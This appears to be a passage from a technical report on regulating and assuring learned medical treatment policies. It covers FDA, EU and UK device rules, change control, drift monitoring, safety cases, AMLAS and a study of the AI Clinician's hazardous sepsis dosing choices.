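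A well-controlled investigation needs a comparison group, which may be historical. With a historical group, researchers compare patients who used the device with earlier patients who did not. An off-policy evaluation has only the earlier patients, because nobody has yet been treated under the policy. A manufacturer may submit an off-policy estimate, but it would be weak evidence that the device is effective.

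Under the regulation, researchers should also test a device whose design and performance are standardised. An algorithm that updates itself every week, as Oralytics did, meets this requirement only if the developer fixes the updating procedure in advance and treats that procedure as the device.

### Routes to market

US law divides medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and reporting. Class II devices must also meet *special controls*, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

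A new type of device starts in class III automatically, however low its risk. Its developer can ask the FDA to move it to class I or II through De Novo classification. Once the FDA has done so, other developers can use the shorter 510(k) route, in which they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Tandem Diabetes Care used the De Novo process for Control-IQ in 2019. The resulting order, the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), created a class II category for software that calculates drug doses from glucose readings and commands a pump to deliver them. The FDA cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm in the same category in December 2025 (FDA, 2025).

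The definition does not distinguish a learned rule from one that engineers wrote. A learned insulin policy could therefore use the 510(k) route if the FDA found it substantially equivalent to an existing controller. A closed-loop system for vasopressors could not use this category, which covers only glucose control.

### Special controls for insulin controllers

The special controls cover more than the dosing rule:

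| Subject | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Clinical performance | Data from the intended users in realistic situations, with each type of insulin or a reason for omitting it |
| Human factors | A study showing that intended users can operate the device safely |
| Connected devices | Performance specifications for sensors and pumps, and a way to ensure that they meet them |
| Lost signals | Tests showing that treatment stays safe during and after an interruption |
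| Hazards | An analysis that traces every hazard to a control and shows that each control works in the final design |
| Records | A stored log of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections |
| Labelling | The rates of severe low blood sugar and other harms seen in the clinical study |

The FDA can also require data collection after launch to look for rare harms. The bionic pancreas trial, for example, was too small to measure such harms.

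The rules sensibly address the safety of the sensor as well as the controller. A controller may normally accept readings only from a glucose monitor that meets the FDA's separate requirements. This makes a shield less likely to act on a wrong reading, but the warning about hydroxyurea shows that it still can.

Most of the requirements depend on the FDA's judgement. The order repeatedly requires evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", and it sets no minimum number of patients or maximum rate of low blood sugar. This lets the FDA ask for more evidence about an unfamiliar algorithm, but a developer can't tell from the order alone how much will be enough.

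### When advice is exempt

Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device in 2016. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives that professional recommendations.
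4. It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies them. A "pattern" means repeated measurements, so one laboratory glucose result is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. The FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* describes the new wording on this point as more a clarification than a change.

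The FDA first issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers such software to fail the third criterion, because it directs the professional instead of offering options. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

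This policy is called *enforcement discretion*. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse the policy. According to the National Law Review, the new guidance loosens positions that the FDA had defended only a year earlier, when it rejected a formal petition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision is not a fundamental shift, because many earlier policies remain.

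The FDA also moved its limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth. It reasons that a professional who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. The move changes little in practice, since urgent advice still fails, now under the fourth criterion. For example, the new discretion covers software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but not the risk over the next 24 hours.

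### Applying the criteria

Neither a sepsis dosing adviser like the AI Clinician nor a closed-loop insulin system would qualify for the exemption.

| Criterion | Sepsis dosing adviser | Closed-loop insulin system |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Probably fails if it uses frequent vital signs | Fails, because it uses continuous glucose readings |
| Medical information | Laboratory results qualify, but a pattern of vital signs does not | Fails for the same reason |
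| Recommendations to a professional | Fails if it shows one dose, could pass with a list | Fails, because it delivers the dose itself |
| Independent review | Fails, because septic shock is urgent | Fails, because nobody reviews each dose |

The FDA counts some software that closely parallels learned treatment policies as medical devices. Examples include software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration, and software that raises an alarm for sepsis. A calculator that gives people with diabetes a mealtime insulin dose is also a device, even though the user decides whether to inject.

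In another of the FDA's examples, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt if it also meets the fourth criterion. To qualify in the same way, a sepsis adviser would have to work without frequent vital signs, offer several options and be limited to non-emergency use, which would make it of little use in septic shock.

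The FDA's enforcement discretion would not cover a sepsis adviser that shows one dose, even if urgency were not a problem. Clinicians disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors, so more than one option is usually appropriate. Many other policies that might improve care face the same difficulty. Lee and colleagues' diuretic policy makes a slower, daily decision, but nearly all its estimated benefit came from two states in which clinicians chose both options. The discretion fits best where clinicians already agree, which is where a learned policy has the least to add. The FDA has not defined when only one option is "clinically appropriate", so developers may interpret the phrase more generously.

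The language model for colon cancer is harder to classify. Its decision is not urgent, and it uses text and results from the record. But it gives one plan when several may be defensible, and it learned from a score instead of from studies an oncologist could look up. The FDA treats software that ranks cancer drugs as potentially exempt when it identifies the clinical studies behind the ranking, but treats software that similarly ranks depression treatments as a device when it does not supply the full study reports.

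The FDA does not require evidence of benefit before exempt software is released. Under the fourth criterion, the main safeguard is a clinician's ability to review the advice. Yet in the prescribing experiments, explanations hardly changed how doctors used advice, and the physicians in the simulation still let some unsafe doses through. The exemption is therefore easier to defend for software that matches patients to published guidelines than for a policy whose advice comes from patterns in past records.

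### Withdrawn and unfinished guidance

According to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew its December 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, one day after revising the decision support guidance. In the withdrawn guidance, the FDA had asked developers to show that the software's output is linked to the medical condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that its output achieves the intended purpose in patients.

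McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, links the withdrawal to a wider relaxation of digital health rules. The legal standard did not change, however, because guidance is not binding. The FDA's decision support guidance of 29 January still lists the withdrawn guidance among existing policies and links to the international regulators' version. Developers can reasonably keep using its structure, though they can no longer cite a clear FDA recommendation for it.

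In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life and applying to market them. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA listed the final version among its priorities for the year beginning October 2026, along with draft guidance on generative AI.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that is relevant to treatment policies built from language models. It ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how serious an error would be. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a two-stage test modelled on how clinicians are trained and credentialed. Developers would first use benchmarks to test the software's knowledge and safe behaviour, then confirm its performance under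 clinical conditions. The evidence for the second stage could range from tests on past patient data and silent trials to a randomised study.

Another question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). This approach makes sense when monitoring can detect harm quickly and staff can reverse it, so it suits a glucose controller better than a sepsis policy whose main outcome is known only after 90 days.

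### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III, the highest, if a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A sepsis dosing adviser would probably be in class III. The regulation also puts closed-loop systems in class III, so an insulin controller can be class II in the United States and class III in the EU. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation, including the rule for software.

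Manufacturers must carry out a *clinical evaluation*, in which they plan, collect and assess clinical data and justify the amount of evidence. For a class III device, this generally includes a clinical investigation on patients. A *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, reviews the evaluation. Manufacturers must continue the evaluation after the device goes on sale.

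The regulation defines clinical data as information from the use of a device, so a bound calculated from records that predate the policy does not easily fit the definition. Such a bound could help justify a clinical investigation, but it is unlikely to replace one.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of duties. It treats a medical device as high-risk if the device uses AI and needs review by a notified body. The manufacturer must then manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. This oversight includes making users aware of automation bias.

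The Act also requires manufacturers to declare a system's accuracy, which is hard to define for a treatment policy. Nobody knows the correct dose for each patient with sepsis, so agreement with clinicians would be a poor measure. An estimated policy value, reported with its uncertainty interval and assumptions, would be more relevant.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers considered leaving devices mainly to medical device law but decided to keep them under both that law and the EU AI Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) confirms the 2028 date and notes that it applies even if the technical standards are not ready.

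The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market by that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. Developers who frequently retrain a policy will have to decide which changes are significant. To reduce duplication, the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026).

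### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under rules derived from older European law. Those rules put much medical software in the lowest class, for which manufacturers largely certify their own products. The MHRA has said it intends to raise the class of many such products. Until it does, software that recommends treatment could face much less outside review in Britain than in the EU. The NHS also applies its own clinical safety standards.

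The MHRA launched the *AI Airlock* in 2024 as a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which developers and regulators work together on problems that existing rules handle badly. The pilot included a platform for monitoring AI products after hospitals install them. Taking part does not give a product approval, and regulators can't learn from a handful of products how a rule would work for the whole market. But the programme helps them find out which evidence is practical to collect before they require it.

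RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026) reports that American and British officials were still discussing how to adapt their regulatory frameworks to generative AI in October 2026.

### Changing a policy after approval

In the United States, a manufacturer must normally file a new submission with the FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A developer that retrains a policy every few months could therefore face repeated reviews. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

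Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, a manufacturer's plan for changing a device has three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. For example, a plan could allow the developer of a sepsis policy for adults to retrain it on new records from the same kind of patient, but not to extend it to children.

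For example, a plan might allow a new version only if:

- it never exceeds the existing dose limits
- its recommendations differ from the old version's for no more than 2% of patients
- the 95% limit on new, unused records rules out a rise in mortality of more than one percentage point

For the mortality condition, the plan should divide the allowed error among the expected updates (for example, 1% for each of five) and compare every version with one that did well in a trial.

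Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer specified them at the first assessment. In 2023 the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada jointly published principles for change control plans, under which plans should be limited in scope and based on evidence.

### Why a bound lapses

A bound on a policy's value applies to one version of the policy in one population. If either changes, the bound no longer applies without a further argument.

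Sometimes that argument is easy. Suppose a valid bound limits mortality under version 1 to 23%, and version 2 would give different advice at some point to at most 2% of the same patients. The other 98% would receive identical treatment, so mortality under version 2 would be at most 25% even if every affected patient died. If clinicians make the final decision, this also assumes that they respond to the same advice in the same way.

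The argument soon fails as differences become more common. If two versions disagree at 1% of decisions and the disagreements are independent, about 17% of patients will have at least one disagreement over 18 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁸). The limit would then rise from 23% to about 40%, and the developer would need a new estimate.

A change in the population can reverse a benefit even if the policy stays the same. In the earlier example of a harmed subgroup, mortality under the new policy was 40% in 5% of patients and about 16.8% in everyone else. At a hospital where the subgroup makes up 20% of patients, overall mortality would be

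0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 16.8% ≈ 21.5%,

which is worse than the 20% under current care.

A formal proof also no longer applies after a developer retrains the neural network, because it covers only the old network. It is easier to redo than clinical evidence, since a solver can check the new network against the same rule without new patient data. The patient model may still need new evidence if the patient population has changed.

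Records collected after a system is deployed can be less informative than older ones. When a closed-loop system gives every patient the dose it selects, nobody receives the alternatives, so the records have no overlap with any new version that would select differently. A system that only advises clinicians causes a milder form of the same problem if they usually follow its advice. Randomising some decisions between acceptable doses would preserve overlap for those doses.

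### Monitoring for drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the patients, the measurements, clinical practice or the effects of treatment. A hospital can detect some kinds of drift within days by comparing recent inputs with the training records. For example, a new laboratory method might raise every reading of one blood test by 10%, which would shift patients into different states.

A treatment policy can also cause drift. If it gives more vasopressor early, patients' blood pressure 12 hours later will differ from that in the old records. A drift alarm might then mean that the treatment is working, that it is causing harm, or that a monitor is faulty. Outcomes can also get worse without triggering an alarm, because a new drug may make the old doses less suitable while hardly changing the recorded inputs.

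Hospitals need to monitor patient outcomes as well as the software's inputs. They can also track how often clinicians reject the software's advice and how often it reaches a dose limit. These counts are available quickly, but a falling rejection rate may mean either that the advice has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

A hospital will want to check outcomes continually, with no fixed end. The O'Brien–Fleming rule allows only a planned number of checks, and an ordinary significance test repeated indefinitely will almost certainly give a false alarm.

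A *sequential test* can stay valid however often someone looks. Suppose mortality under a policy should be no higher than 22%, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 25%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates the score after each patient:

- after a death, it multiplies the score by 25/22, or about 1.14
- after a survival, it multiplies the score by 75/78, or about 0.96

If the true mortality is 22%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

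0.22 × (25/22) + 0.78 × (75/78) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

The score works like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, because otherwise the gambler's average money would exceed £1. So if the hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, its chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%, even if staff check after every patient for years. The limit also holds if mortality is below 22%.

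If true mortality is 25% from the start, the score reaches 20 after an average of about 1,200 patients. If mortality is 40%, it takes about 110 patients.

A network that treats 10,000 patients a year would admit 1,200 in about six weeks. But if the outcome is survival at 90 days, the network would treat about 2,500 more before all the results arrived. If the update led to three extra deaths per 100 patients, it would have caused about 110 by then. Earlier outcomes, such as death in hospital, would shorten the delay.

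A long period of good results also delays the detection of a later rise in mortality. After 5,000 patients with 22% mortality, the score would typically be around four millionths. If mortality then rose to 25%, the test would take about 6,000 more patients to raise an alarm. The hospital can restart the score at 1 after each software update, dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among the updates. Or it can reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which is called a *cumulative sum chart*. The chart responds faster to a late change but no longer limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm. With these settings, it would raise a false alarm roughly every 7,000 patients, or every eight months in this network.

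The test does not identify the cause of a rise in mortality. If a bad winter brings sicker patients and raises mortality to 25%, the score will grow even though the policy has not changed. Randomly keeping some patients on an earlier version of the policy would show whether the newer version or sicker patients caused the rise.

### Where bounds and proofs could enter a submission

Neither section 860.7 nor the special controls for insulin controllers require a high-confidence bound from past records or a formal proof. The EU's device regulation and AI Act do not specifically require one either. Developers can still use both kinds of evidence at several stages:

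| Stage | Possible use of a statistical bound | Possible use of a formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start a trial | To argue that the policy is unlikely to be much worse than current care | To show that doses stay within limits on a patient model |
| Software verification | Limited, unless the specification allows a rate of failure | To show that the software never breaks a written rule for stated inputs |
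| Change control plan | To set a test that each new version must pass | To check each new version against the same rule |
| Monitoring after release | To limit the rate of a harm that staff can count | To define the conditions under which the device must stop or warn |

A bound on policy value is most naturally used when seeking permission to start a trial. In the United States, a study of a device that poses a significant risk needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics committee. They must decide whether earlier evidence justifies exposing patients to the device, and they can require close supervision and rules for stopping the study.

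Formal proofs fit most easily into hazard analysis. If an insulin controller could overdose a patient after receiving an impossible sensor reading, a proof could show that the software delivers no insulin for any reading outside the permitted range, including readings that ordinary tests would miss. The special controls require safe operation when incoming data are outside specified limits.

No public FDA decision summary appears to rely on a high-confidence off-policy bound or a formal proof as its main evidence for a learned treatment policy. This absence is weak evidence about what manufacturers do in private, because public summaries may omit details of software verification. The UVA/Padova simulator is a partial precedent, but only for preclinical testing.

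## The assurance case and the place of a bound in it

A safety board may receive a statistical bound, a formal proof and a trial result for the same treatment policy and still not know whether the policy is safe enough to use. An assurance case sets out in writing how the evidence combines to support a conclusion about safety, so that people outside the project can check the reasoning.

### Hazards, claims and evidence

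The current edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment (ISO, 2019). A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous situation* is one that exposes somebody to a hazard. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. In sepsis, excess fluid is a hazard. A patient who already has too much fluid and is about to receive more is in a hazardous situation, and the harm could be fluid in the lungs.

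A *safety requirement* is a condition the system must meet to keep a risk acceptable, such as a limit on how much fluid the software may recommend for a patient.

The FDA defines the parts of a safety case in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, its 2014 guidance for pump manufacturers. A *claim* is a statement about a property of the system. *Evidence* is the supporting information, such as test data, analyses or expert opinion. The *argument* is the explanation of why the evidence is enough to support the claim, and how confident a reader should be in it. Suppose the claim is that an adviser never recommends more than a set dose, and the evidence is a solver's proof. The argument would have to establish that the solver covered every input the software can receive, and that the hospital installed the version the solver checked.

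### Risk management under ISO 14971

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer starts with a plan that includes its criteria for acceptable risk. The manufacturer identifies the hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm each could cause. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer adds a *risk control*, such as a cap on the dose, and checks that the control works and creates no new risk. The risk that remains is the *residual risk*. The manufacturer then judges all the residual risks together and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale.

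The standard requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. A bound can therefore show that a criterion has been met, but not that the criterion was the right one. If none of 300 patients experiences a particular harm, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on the rate of that harm. A manufacturer might accept that limit for a brief fall in blood pressure but not for death.

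ISO (2026) published guidance in June on applying the standard to machine learning. According to the final draft, the guidance adds no new process or requirements. It recommends setting a device's performance criteria at the start of development, because test results could otherwise influence the choice of criteria. It also recommends that the risk management team include people who know what the data mean in clinical practice. The guidance excludes large language models and generative AI, so it would not cover the language model for colon cancer treatment.

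### The NHS standards

NHS's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* explains that, in England, the standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. Manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents throughout development. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the documents that show compliance with DCB0129: a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report.

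This division suits learned treatment policies, because the manufacturer can show that the software respects its dose limits but cannot check every assumption. The hospital can more easily find out whether laboratory results arrive late, whether its patients resemble those in the training records, and whether a senior doctor is available at night. A bound computed at other hospitals therefore needs support from the deploying hospital's own safety case.

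The current versions date from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, focus groups in 2025 found gaps in the standards' coverage of artificial intelligence and of monitoring after installation, and considered the checks on compliance too weak. A consultation on improving the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

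### How the FDA came to ask for safety cases

An infusion pump delivers drugs or fluids at a programmed rate. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) says the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with these pumps from 2005 through 2009, including injuries and deaths. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period. Fourteen were in the most serious category, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

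Some of the reported events may have been users' mistakes, but the FDA traced many to design faults. On one pump, a fault called "key bounce" sometimes caused a single press of the zero key to register as two zeros, which could turn a rate of 10 into 100. Other pumps did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, and entering pounds as kilograms could more than double a weight-based dose. The agency had dealt with such failures mostly case by case, and the same kinds of problems kept recurring across manufacturers.

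In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance that asked manufacturers to submit a safety assurance case with each new or changed pump. It finalised the guidance in December 2014. The agency's reason was that manufacturers could have corrected many of the design problems during verification and validation (Federal Register, 2014). The guidance, which is not binding, recommends tracing every hazardous situation to at least one control and showing that each control works in the final design. It also recommends a *confidence case*, a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete.

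The first attempts went badly, judging by the headline of Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). CDRH is the FDA's device centre. The agency later reviewed a pilot of 30 submissions made between April 2010 and August 2012. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but that more pumps were cleared, fewer applications were withdrawn, and the FDA's own review time did not change significantly. These results don't show whether safety cases prevented injuries.

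A safety case is also easier to make for a pump than for a treatment policy. A pump has to deliver the dose that somebody programmed, so engineers can measure its errors. A learned policy chooses the dose, so its safety case has to address whether that dose is right.

### AMLAS

AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with a template argument that the developers fill in with their own evidence. The sepsis examples in this table are invented.

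| Stage | Example for a sepsis adviser |
|---|---|
| Scope | The hospital needs severe low blood pressure treated promptly, and a doctor approves every dose |
| Safety requirements | For a mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg, the model must not recommend withholding vasopressors and giving almost no fluid |
| Data | The records must include enough such patients, from similar units, with accurate doses |
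| Learning | The developers justify their choice of model and test it during development |
| Verification | They check the requirement on data that they did not use in development |
| Deployment | They test the installed software with the hospital's own monitors and records |

Developers may have to return to an earlier stage. For example, if verification shows that the model often leaves low blood pressure untreated, they may need more data or a different requirement.

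It is difficult to turn a clinical aim into a measurable requirement because developers generally cannot measure safety directly from a model. Hawkins and colleagues recommend requirements for performance and for robustness, where robustness means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. For a cancer-screening model, performance could mean the share of cancers it detects. A sepsis policy has no such score, so its developers have to use an estimated policy value, a list of forbidden doses, or both.

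AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples in a fixed dataset. Hawkins and colleagues say it may also be useful for reinforcement learning, particularly its guidance on requirements and data. Their guidance on data applies directly. They cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data were 93.6% male, although doctors would use it for both sexes.

The method also assumes that the requirements taken from the wider system are correct. If the hospital's safety team has overlooked a hazard, the developers can complete all six stages without finding it. The overall safety case has to justify that assumption. The process also produces substantial paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence.

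### The AI Clinician safety study

Festor and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. Using expert opinion and published research, they defined four scenarios in which a patient probably receives too much or too little of one or both treatments. They counted these scenarios in 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure, and CVP is central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Both are in mmHg.

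| Scenario | Patient | Hazardous choice | How often clinicians made it | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) | Low blood pressure has no clear threshold |
| B | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms/kg/minute of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) | High blood pressure has no clear threshold, and some patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need it |
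| C | MAP 55 or below and CVP 5 or below | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) | CVP is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient has |
| D | MAP 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) | No clear CVP threshold shows that a patient has too much fluid |

Because the blood pressure thresholds were uncertain, Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of them. The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous choices than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in scenario C was not significant. The significance test treats each decision as independent, although many come from the same patient, so it probably overstates the certainty of the differences.

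Some of the clinicians' choices may have been sensible. In scenario A, clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill by other measures, and may have decided to tolerate it. The researchers tried to exclude patients at the end of life, but some probably remained. In scenario B, clinicians sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. The count therefore measures departures from four rules, and only some of those departures were mistakes.

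Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy. They kept the reward for 90-day survival and subtracted 30 points whenever a decision in the training records met the definition of a hazardous choice. They found by trial and error that 30 points were needed to change the policy.

| Policy | Hazardous choices | Share of all decisions | Reduction from clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | – |
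| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 11.9% |

The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the total in this table. Decisions that met two definitions could account for the difference, but the paper does not explain it.

A relative reduction of 12% leaves 88% of the hazardous choices in place. If a unit received 120 recommendations a day from the retrained policy for similar patients, about two would still be hazardous. The retrained policy made 1,150 fewer hazardous choices than the original AI Clinician, a reduction of only 6%.

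A penalty of 30 points may be too small. If survival and death were still worth +100 and −100, the algorithm would still choose a penalized dose if it appeared to raise survival by more than 15 percentage points. Grouping patients into states could also limit the penalty's effect. If the retrained policy still gave one dose pair to everyone in a state, it could not apply a threshold of 55 mmHg within a state that included patients with pressures of 50 and 60 mmHg.

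A shield that checked each patient's actual readings could block all 18,929 choices, including any that were justified.

The study's estimates of benefit are hard to believe. Off-policy evaluation gave median values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. On a scale from −100 to +100, these would mean that almost nobody died under the original policy and that half the patients died under the clinicians. Mortality in the first version of these records was only about 22.5%. Festor and colleagues point out that the retrained policy should score lower because its score includes the penalties. They conclude that retraining improved safety without substantially reducing performance, but these values are too implausible to support the claim about performance.

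Festor and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient by itself". They did not estimate how the hazardous choices affected patients' outcomes, and they left AMLAS's data and deployment stages for other work. They also name hazards that the four scenarios omit, such as giving a large amount of fluid quickly to a patient with heart failure. Within a wider safety case, the study supports the narrow claim that the retrained policy makes somewhat fewer of four kinds of questionable choice on past records.

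### A worked case for a sepsis adviser

Suppose a developer wants four hospitals to use an adviser that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses. A doctor approves each dose, and 90-day mortality under current care is 25%. The top claim could be:

"For adults with septic shock at these four hospitals, version 1 of the adviser, used by doctors who approve each dose, does not raise 90-day mortality, and its known hazards are adequately controlled."

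The developer has five pieces of evidence, all invented.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Assumption it rests on | Further evidence the assumption needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on benefit from past records | With 95% confidence, the policy would reduce mortality by at least three percentage points, to 22% or less | Overlap, no hidden confounding, and stable clinical practice | Counts of how often clinicians chose the recommended doses, sensitivity bounds, and interviews about what the records omit |
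| Model-checking result | In the patient model, at most 4% of patients accumulate more than 10 litres of fluid | The model predicts how real patients respond to the recommended doses | Comparison with new patients, and a repeat calculation that allows for uncertainty in the model |
| Shield | No dose on the screen matches scenarios A to D | The readings are correct and current, and the thresholds suit the patient | Tests with missing and faulty readings, and a review of blocked doses by clinicians |
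| Silent trial | The software produces timely recommendations from live data, for patients like those in the training records | Conditions during the trial are typical of later use | Repeat tests in another season, and supervised use by a few doctors |
| Randomised trial | Mortality is no higher when doctors see the advice | Later patients, staff and software resemble those in the trial | Monitoring after launch, and a new argument or trial for each major update |

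The randomised trial directly supports the mortality part of the top claim, because it measures what happens to patients when doctors use the adviser. The bound covers only the policy itself, so the developer would need a further claim that doctors do not mostly reject the good advice and accept the bad. Without evidence for that claim, the bound is better used to support a request to start the trial.

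The shield is still needed after a successful trial, because the trial could be too small to detect a rare overdose. The trial is needed too, since the shield can't show that the permitted doses help anyone.

These pieces of evidence must all describe the same system. If the developer computes the bound first and adds the shield later, the bound applies to a policy that the hospital will never use. As with a software update, the worst-case assumption is that every affected patient dies. If the shield changed at least one dose for 3% of patients, the 22% limit would become 25% and the guaranteed benefit would disappear. The developer should compute both the bound and the model-checking result with the shield in place.

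A written case makes such gaps easier to find. AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation, which draws safety arguments as diagrams. A diamond marks any part that still needs development. The assumption of no hidden confounding might stay marked until the randomised trial, because past records cannot confirm it.

### When overlap fails

Now suppose a reviewer counts the clinicians' choices and finds that 10% of patients arrive in states where no clinician ever gave the recommended dose. These patients are sicker than the rest, with a mortality of 40% under current care. Mortality among the other 90% is therefore about 23.3%, since

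0.9 × 23.3% + 0.1 × 40% ≈ 25%.

The developer had used weighted importance sampling, which gives no weight to a patient whose treatment never matched the policy. The limit of 22% therefore describes only the other 90% of patients. Mortality among those patients was 23.3%, so the guaranteed benefit is 1.3 percentage points. Part of the reported three-point benefit came from comparing these less sick patients with all patients.

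For the remaining 10%, the records do not limit mortality under the policy at all. If everyone in this group died, overall mortality would be

0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 100% = 29.8%.

The 29.8% limit is a worst case, not a prediction, and nothing has shown that the policy is harmful. But the bound no longer supports the top claim that mortality stays at or below 25%.

If the developer built the patient model from the same records, the model-checking result fails too. The model has no data on how the recommended dose affects these patients, so its predictions for them rest on the developer's assumptions. The shield still blocks the doses it was designed to block. A silent trial could show how many such patients arrive, but not how the recommended dose would affect them.

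One repair is to have the adviser make no recommendation for these patients, who would then receive current care. If their mortality stays at 40%, the overall limit becomes

0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 40% = 23.8%,

which restores a guaranteed benefit of 1.2 points, provided the other assumptions hold. The developer should recompute the limit on records that played no part in this decision. The top claim must also say that the adviser does not cover the sickest tenth of patients, who have the most to gain from better treatment.

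A randomised trial could include them instead, since it needs no overlap in past records. An ethics committee would need other reasons to think the untried doses are tolerable, such as physiological evidence or experience with slightly lower doses. If the trial succeeded and included enough of these patients, the mortality claim would no longer depend on the old records.

### Criticisms and replies

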